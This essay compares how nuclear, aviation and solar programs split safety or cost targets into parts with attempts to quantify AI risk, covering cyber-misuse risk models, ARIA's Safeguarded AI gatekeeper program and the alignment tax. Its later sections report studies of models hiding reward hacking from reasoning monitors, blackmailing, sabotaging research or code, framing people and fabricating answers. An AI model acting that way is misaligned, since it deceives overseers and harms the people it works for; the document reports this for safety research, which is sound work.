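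A fixed split can penalize a good design, as it did with efficient solar modules that cost more than 50 cents per watt. Suppose a new reactor damages its core only once per million years, but its containment fails in half of those accidents. Large releases would be 20 times rarer than the limit, yet the reactor would miss the one-in-ten target for containment failure. The commissioners recognized this problem in 1990 and told the staff not to let the containment target discourage prevention. They considered the divided objectives useful as guidance but did not want them imposed as requirements.

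The limits also apply to each reactor separately, so a fleet's total risk grows with the number of reactors. A hundred reactors that each just met the core damage limit would average one core damage accident per century.

Core damage and large early release are measures for light-water reactors, the most common type in the United States. They may not suit reactors with a different kind of fuel or containment. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) discusses an NRC staff proposal for a broader measure that would work for any reactor technology.

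The NRC left some risks out of the division. It excluded sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk, though it intended to keep it very low by other means. The advisory committee also wanted a target for how well a plant's staff ran it, and called this essential, but nobody had worked out how to express it as a number. The commissioners agreed that operation was vital to safety and told the NRC staff to treat it as a major uncertainty.

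### Dividing a hundredfold reduction

Logarithms turn the multiplication of layers into addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get it, so the logarithm of 10 is 1 and the logarithm of 100 is 2.

Suppose a regulator wants to make an accident 100 times rarer with two independent safety layers. Each layer could cut the risk by a factor of 10, or one could cut it by a factor of 5 and the other by a factor of 20. In both cases the factors multiply to 100, so their base-10 logarithms add up to 2 (1 + 1, or roughly 0.7 + 1.3). The regulator can divide that total between the layers much as DOE divided its 100 cents.

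The nuclear limits fit this scheme. Starting from one accident per reactor-year, preventing core damage must reduce the frequency by a factor of 10,000 and the containment by another factor of 10, for a total reduction of 100,000. As with the one-dollar-per-watt target, other splits would give the same total, such as factors of 1,000 and 100.

The airplane target goes from one in a million to one in a billion through the other kind of division, although the steps look similar. Regulators first assigned a tenth of the accident risk, or one in ten million, and then divided that tenth among 100 conditions, which left one in a billion for each. This made each target smaller without adding any protection. Layers of protection are multiplied only within each condition.

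### When layers fail together

All of this depends on the layers failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw disables several layers at once. The FAA lists possible causes in an airplane, including a local fire, leaking fluid, a lost power supply, a faulty sensor that several systems rely on, and mistakes in design or maintenance. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the connection to the grid, and the tsunami it set off flooded most of the backup generators.

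Even a little sharing does a lot of damage. Take two layers that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, both fail in 1 case out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables both:

- The shared cause strikes in 0.1% of cases, or 1 in 1,000.
- Each layer also fails by itself in the remaining 0.9%, and both do so by coincidence in 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%.
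- The total is about 0.108%, or 1 in 925.

The system is almost 11 times as likely to fail as the simple product suggests. The second layer was supposed to supply two factors of ten and supplies about one. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help:

| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared by all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
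| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Once the shared cause accounts for most of the risk, money spent on another layer of the same kind is mostly wasted. Only removing the cause or adding a layer immune to it helps. In the two-layer example, failures from the shared cause would have to fall from a tenth of each layer's failures to a hundredth to keep the total risk within double the ideal figure.

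Shared failures matter more when the target is smaller. Suppose, for simplicity, that each flight hour is a separate trial. Two independent parts that each fail once in 32,000 hours would then fail together about once in a billion hours. If they shared a tenth of their failures, they would fail together about once in 320,000 hours, roughly 3,000 times as often.

The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, so if the combined failures could cause one, the manufacturer has to separate the parts or change the design, however low the product of their failure rates. It also has to look for links between failures by studying which systems sit close together, what an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could damage, and which errors could affect several parts.

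Such searches can still miss things. The first big American study of reactor risk came out in 1975. Fifteen years later, an NRC study of five plants noted that experience had uncovered dependencies between systems and common-mode failures that were less well recognized in 1975. Experience had also revealed new ways to stop an accident in progress, so not all the corrections raised the estimated risk.

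### Criticism of the numbers

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticized nuclear regulation, pointed out that similar plants can have very different calculated risks. The Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee have the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The calculated likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar was at first 13 times that at Sequoyah, and only twice as high after recalculation. The group also reported that a backup system for shutting down General Electric reactors was much less reliable in practice than stated in the risk studies.

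Sister plants can differ for good reasons, such as their sites or how their owners maintain them. But recalculation shrank the gap from 13 to 2, which suggests that most of it came from the calculation. The correction was a factor of more than six, and the containment's entire share of the nuclear target is only a factor of ten.

The NRC and its advisers conceded much of this early on. In 1987 the advisory committee wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk." It still thought the numbers would help the staff and the industry make more consistent decisions, as long as the rules left enough margin for error. In 1990 the commissioners said the uncertainties were too large for the numbers to serve as licensing standards. They wanted the staff to use the safety goals to judge the regulations as a whole, not to make decisions about individual plants.

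That reply became less convincing in 1997, when the staff proposed using the core damage and release limits to assess changes that owners wanted to make at their plants. The owner of a plant above a limit would be expected to propose only changes that lowered the risk or left it the same. An error in the plant's calculated risk could then affect what the owner was allowed to do, even though the limits were still officially guidance.

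The FAA is similarly cautious about its one-in-a-billion figure. It says that data on part failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, that it does not consider it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors, and that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. A calculation that puts a failure below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the underlying rule, partly to address accidents and incidents in service, but did not change the Concorde figures.

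It kept them because airplanes built this way have been acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for the method as a whole, including the ban on catastrophic single failures and the search for common causes. It is much weaker evidence for the specific number, because nobody knows whether airliners would have been less safe under the same rules with a limit of one in 100 million.

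## Whether AI safety goals have been divided in the same way

No government, company or research program seems to have divided a goal for AI safety the way DOE divided its dollar, though several have come part of the way. The SunShot division had four features that serve as a test:

- **One unit.** DOE stated every target in dollars per watt.
- **Parts that sum to the whole.** A plant that met the targets of 50, 10 and 40 cents also met the target of one dollar.
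- **A measured baseline.** DOE knew roughly what each part cost in 2010.
- **An owner with money for each part.** DOE had teams and funding programs for modules, power electronics and balance of system.

SunShot itself did not fully meet this standard. DOE's figures for the 2010 balance of system ranged from $1.29 to $2.20, and three budget lines shared responsibility for it. The test is therefore whether an AI safety goal comes about as close to meeting the standard as SunShot did.

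AI safety covers at least misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system itself acts against the intentions of its developers and users. The goals that might be divisible are limits on risk, limits on the cost of safety, and research missions.

### Capability limits and risk limits

Most leading AI companies base their safety limits on what their models can do, not on how much harm the models may cause. They test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network, and promise stronger safeguards if its ability reaches a certain level. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a level a capability threshold. A risk threshold would instead cap the harm, for example by setting the largest acceptable increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of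 damage.

Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend that companies choose a risk threshold, derive capability thresholds from it, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. The NRC did much the same when it turned a limit on deaths near a reactor into limits on core damage and large releases. But the NRC had studies connecting releases to deaths, while AI companies have little evidence connecting test scores to harm.

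Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates current practice. It has separate assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control over the model. Google compares the model with capability levels specific to each domain. These levels have no common unit, so a model just below all of them would pass as easily as one far below all of them, though the two models' combined risks could be very different.

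The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the same four risks. Under the code, each company defines and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code sets no combined limit on the four risks.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, wants companies to measure the risk itself. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability is only the source of a risk, so a company that measures capability alone can't tell how much a safeguard lowers the risk, or whether two capabilities that seem harmless separately are dangerous together. The paper points to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flying.

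SaferAI has also proposed pairing "key risk indicators", such as a model's score on a hacking test, with "key control indicators", which measure how well the safeguards work. As the risk indicator rises, the control indicator must rise too, to keep the risk below a fixed limit. This is the closest equivalent in AI safety to a component target derived from a top-line figure. Setting the numbers requires knowing how test scores translate into harm.

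### A ransomware model, factor by factor

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted that translation for nine kinds of cyberattack. They measure all nine in expected economic damage per year, in U.S. dollars, and calculate it the same way each time:

**yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

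One model covers moderately skilled criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, encrypting the victim's data and demanding payment to restore it. Murray and colleagues break an attack into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that the attack fails if any stage fails. They therefore calculate the attack's overall chance of success by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, given success at the previous one.

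The numbers in the next table are made up to show the arithmetic and are not SaferAI's estimates. Suppose an attack has five stages, with success rates of 50%, 40%, 50%, 40% and 50%. The product of these rates is 2%. If AI raises each rate by a tenth, to 55% or 44%, the product rises to 3.2%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 16% |
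| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3.2% | 1.61 | 41% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Expected yearly damage | $50 million | $159 million | 3.19 | 100% |

The damage more than triples, although no factor grows by more than about 60%. The last column uses logarithms to divide the increase among the factors, as with layers of nuclear safety. A regulator could divide a limit the same way. For example, it could keep the total increase below 50% by allowing each of the four factors to grow by up to 10%, since 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.46, a 46% increase.

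The nine scenarios are simpler to combine because their expected damages add up exactly, even when the attacks share a cause. If ransomware costs an average of $50 million a year and data theft $30 million, together they cost an average of $80 million, whether or not both exploit the same software flaw. Only the chance of an exceptionally bad year depends on how closely the two are linked. A limit on expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks could therefore be divided into dollar amounts for each kind of attack that add up to the limit.

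DOE's three components covered the whole price of a solar plant, but the nine scenarios are not a complete list of attacks. Murray and colleagues chose them to represent a much larger set, and left out attacks that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others, or unlikely to benefit from AI. They modelled only economic damage, although a cyberattack on a hospital or a water plant can also kill people.

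Some scenarios may also overlap. Two of the models describe the same kind of criminals, one attacking small companies and the other attacking large ones, to see whether AI helps attackers move up to better-defended victims. Groups that moved up would have less time for small companies, so adding the two results could count some attackers twice.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for each factor. The police can reduce the number of criminal groups, and companies can limit the damage by keeping backups. An AI developer's safeguards affect several factors at once, because a model that refuses to help makes attacks rarer and less successful. Murray and colleagues leave those safeguards out by assuming that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous capabilities. In the made-up example, safeguards would have to prevent 69% of the damage to bring it back to $50 million.

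### How reliable the estimates are

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues used reports from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from the few years before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model, and the researchers generally accepted the corrections. The result is a real baseline, though rougher than DOE's. Nobody can observe it again because it describes a world without useful AI, whereas an analyst could check the price of a solar module every month.

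Estimates of AI's effect had to come from expert judgment. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. They estimated what each factor in the ransomware model would be if criminals had an AI that could solve a given test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering five problems for each of ten factors, and revised them after a group discussion.

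Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. For the ransomware model, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Lowering one quantity by 70% divides the final result by 3.3, and lowering two divides it by 11. The human and AI estimates of the total increase in damage sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

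DOE's two main starting prices for a large solar plant, $3.40 and $4 per watt, differed by less than a fifth, but even that difference changed how hard the target looked. A tenfold error could determine whether an AI model passes a limit.

The human experts also disagreed with one another, again mostly about quantities. They disagreed more about the harder problems on which future risk depends. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. A few very high estimates pulled the average for total damage above the middle half of the range, so a limit on average damage would depend heavily on the most pessimistic experts.

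Murray and colleagues found that AI with October 2025 capabilities increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and that an AI able to solve all the test problems would increase it much further. Models have improved so much since then that the higher estimates are probably closer to today's risk. None of the four factors dominated across the scenarios, so a regulator couldn't control the risk by watching only one.

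Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use a coarser method. They multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. They place the result in one of several wide bands, which together span many orders of magnitude. They combine this band with a band for severity to get one of ten risk levels. They also provide a workbook for assessors to record their reasoning.

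Bands reflect uncertainty better, but they are hard to use as a budget. If a band covers a factor of ten, two risks in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and several risks at the top of one band can add up to a total in the next. An assessor can use bands to decide which risk to tackle first, but not to check whether a set of limits adds up to an acceptable total.

### Research programs with parts but no total

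Research programs do better on the fourth feature because they have to choose whom to fund. Safeguarded AI is the closest to SunShot in form. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the program's budget as £59 million. The program originally aimed to provide numerical safety guarantees for AI like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

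Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned to do this with a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only if a mathematical proof showed that the risk was below a set limit. David Dalrymple, the program's first director, divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer one objection:

| Original area | Objection it had to answer | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can define safety in the real world precisely enough to prove it | Expanded and renamed "Tooling" |
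| Machine learning | An AI that provably met such a definition would not be competitive | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to Tooling |
| Applications | Nobody would use it even if it worked | Refocused, starting with cybersecurity |

Dalrymple set two numerical targets for the whole approach. It had to make advanced AI acceptably safe in less than 15 years, and during that time it had to deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He argued that countries and companies would have no reason to agree to the approach unless it met those targets. But he did not divide either target among the areas.

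The areas also had different measures of success, which were sensible for judging research but could not be added together. ARIA would judge the theory researchers largely by how much they built on one another's work, and the interface designers by users' reviews. The application teams would create performance tests for the machine learning team.

Partial success in one area also would not have made up for failure in another. Dalrymple thought that success in any of the three would be valuable, but that a path to safe advanced AI required all of them. Even a perfect proof checker could not replace a system that no one had managed to train. If each area had an independent 60% chance of success, all three would succeed only 22% of the time. By contrast, a solar plant with modules at 60 cents per watt can still meet the dollar-per-watt target if its racks are cheap enough.

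The plan changed in its second year. Nora Ammann gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0 (May 2026): AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and an international agreement to use gatekeepers soon had become less likely. ARIA adds that the program had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann had by then replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser.

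Ammann phrases the parts of the Tooling area as questions, such as how people and AI can best work together on checking proofs. Together, the parts are now meant to let large groups of AI agents produce software and models with machine-checked proofs of correctness. In the current funding call, teams build security-critical software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it. The program is due to end in late 2027.

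When Congress gave DOE less than half the money it wanted for module research and manufacturing, the module target stayed at 50 cents, and anyone could see how far away it was. ARIA had no shared total, so when it cancelled one area and moved almost a third of its budget to Tooling, it had no figure for what Tooling now had to deliver in return.

Other research programs have less of the structure:

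- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for research grants. It lists open problems by field, from complexity theory to cognitive science, but doesn't estimate how much of the overall problem each field covers.
- In July 2023, OpenAI promised its "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The 20% was a budget for the effort, not a measure of safety, and OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its two leaders left.
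- In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal that by 2027 interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, should reliably detect most problems with models.

Anthropic's goal looks like a component target because interpretability is one of several safety methods. But "most" is a share of all the problems in a model, including those nobody has found. Researchers can measure a detection rate for planted faults by counting how many a second team finds, but natural faults may be harder to find. Amodei also did not say how safe a model would be if Anthropic met the goal.

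Anthropic has a public roadmap for some of its most important safety goals, but in November 2026 the roadmap contained no goal for alignment, as Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

### Itemizing the cost of safety

SunShot divided a price, so the closest parallel in AI safety might be what AI researchers call the "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. A low tax matters because companies under competitive pressure may refuse to accept a high one.

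Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, distinguished three such taxes in 2022: worse performance, higher development costs, and later release. Each is measured in a different unit, but a company could convert them all into money by estimating the revenue lost to a weaker or later product. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for an actual model, with a baseline and a target for each item.

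Researchers have measured individual parts of the tax. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, for example, the model got worse at some standard language tests, and mixing in some of the original training reduced the decline. Dalrymple used a simplified game-theory model to put a figure on the whole tax. If safeguarded AI has to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, the tax can be as high as 95%. He hoped the true figure would be about 20%, which is still a tax of 80%. These percentages are assumptions about the world economy, not measurements of an AI system.

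Cost is probably the easiest of the three kinds of goal to divide. The computing bills for a monitoring system and for extra safety tests are both in dollars, so they can be added together, and a specific department pays each one. A company could cap these costs at, say, 10% of the cost of running a model and split that amount among its safety teams.

But such a budget would not measure how safe the system was, and a developer could meet it most easily by dropping the safeguards. DOE faced a mild version of this problem with modules, and required them to last 30 years as well as cost 50 cents per watt. An alignment tax similarly needs a fixed level of safety that the money has to buy, and defining that level again requires measuring risk, which is difficult.

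### Whether separate improvements add up

A division also requires that progress on one part be progress on the whole. Recent training experiments show that it sometimes isn't.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

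Google's fuller report, which Cheng quotes, adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, 100 at the start of training became 126 by the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A team with a target for open discussion of shortcuts would have reported a large success, although the model was cheating more and hiding it more often.

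This run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the open discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

In the second experiment, Anthropic could improve a model's score on a test without fixing much else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied three fictional situations in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved on average across the three.

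| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

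The last two rows have the same score, but the two models performed differently in separate, automated audits. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in those audits. The model trained to give advice did better, though it had seen far less text and nothing that closely resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it removes a warning sign and leaves most of the problem in place.

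Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such test-like situations. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A solar module costs about the same from one plant to the next, but a score of 1% on a safety test may not carry over to a different situation.

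Not all the evidence points this way. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits lasted through later training. The researchers concluded that documents, example conversations and practice tasks all helped. Some safety measures therefore do build on one another, though there is no rule for predicting their combined effect.

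The experiments also show how hard it is to credit each part with a share of the result. The advice examples came from a process with several steps. Misbehaviour was 1% with the full process, 19% without the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's principles more closely, and 2% without the step in which Claude improved the users' questions. These differences of 18 points and one point can't be assumed to hold wherever the steps are used, because rewriting answers might achieve much less with different questions.

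Google DeepMind researchers have tried to assign credit for safety to whole stages of training. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the safety-related behaviour of Google's Gemini models came from the combination of initial training on large amounts of text and later training on example answers, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, contributed little. If this holds, equal targets for the teams in charge of each stage would make no sense. The researchers caution that the finding may not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini.

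Safety failures may also share causes, which would undermine any budget that multiplies their probabilities. According to *Why do models task game*, models that cheat more on tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. This is only a correlation, and the cause could be a general tendency in the model or the priorities of the company that trained it. If there is a common cause, two safeguards that each rely on the model's honesty could fail together.

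Finally, the list of failures that a safety goal would be divided among keeps growing. A year after Anthropic's first blackmail experiments, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud. Aviation regulators also lacked a complete list, but they could use decades of accident records to check that the resulting airplanes were safe enough.

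### Useful numbers or false precision

Murray and colleagues make the best case for using numbers, even though their own estimates vary widely. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can hardly be wrong. But if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage barely changes, people can see the mistake and look for the factor that caused it. Experts who disagree about the total can check whether they differ over the number of attackers or the attackers' chance of success. Murray and colleagues note that nuclear power and aviation also moved from verbal judgments to numbers over time.

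Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, also wants numerical guarantees but said in 2023 that current methods could not provide them. The Next Web (2024) quotes him as saying that the way companies train leading models does not allow "quantitative safety guarantees of any kind", unlike the methods for building bridges or nuclear plants. According to Dalrymple, this is because a developer can test only a finite number of prompts, and a model that behaves well on all of them may still fail on the next one.

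Mathematical proof could cover every case, but only within a model of the world that people have written down. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them. A proof that the chance of harm is below one in a million doesn't show that the real chance is that low if the model leaves out the way the harm occurs.

Numbers can also mislead when people combine them. Some developers write a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, built from many smaller claims. If the argument needs 20 independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all are true is only 36%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the developer would need to be 99.7% sure of every claim. Murray and colleagues concede that their method has part of this problem, but think that stating a range for each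 estimate and carrying it through the calculation makes confident conclusions possible.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the supporters don't want anyone to use today's numbers as limits. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They want defenders to use the models to find where AI helps attackers most, and test designers to use them to find which missing test would most reduce the uncertainty. For example, neither of their two tests measures social engineering, which means tricking people into giving attackers access. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful for these purposes if they are all wrong by about the same factor.

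The case for a numerical budget is also much stronger for some risks than for others. Cybercrime happens constantly and its victims report losses in dollars, so a bad estimate can be found and corrected within a few years. Most years have had no biological attack. Twenty years without one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance had been below about 14%, assuming it stayed constant. For loss of control over an advanced AI, even that weak limit would be of little use, because the systems that might cause it are new and change every few months.
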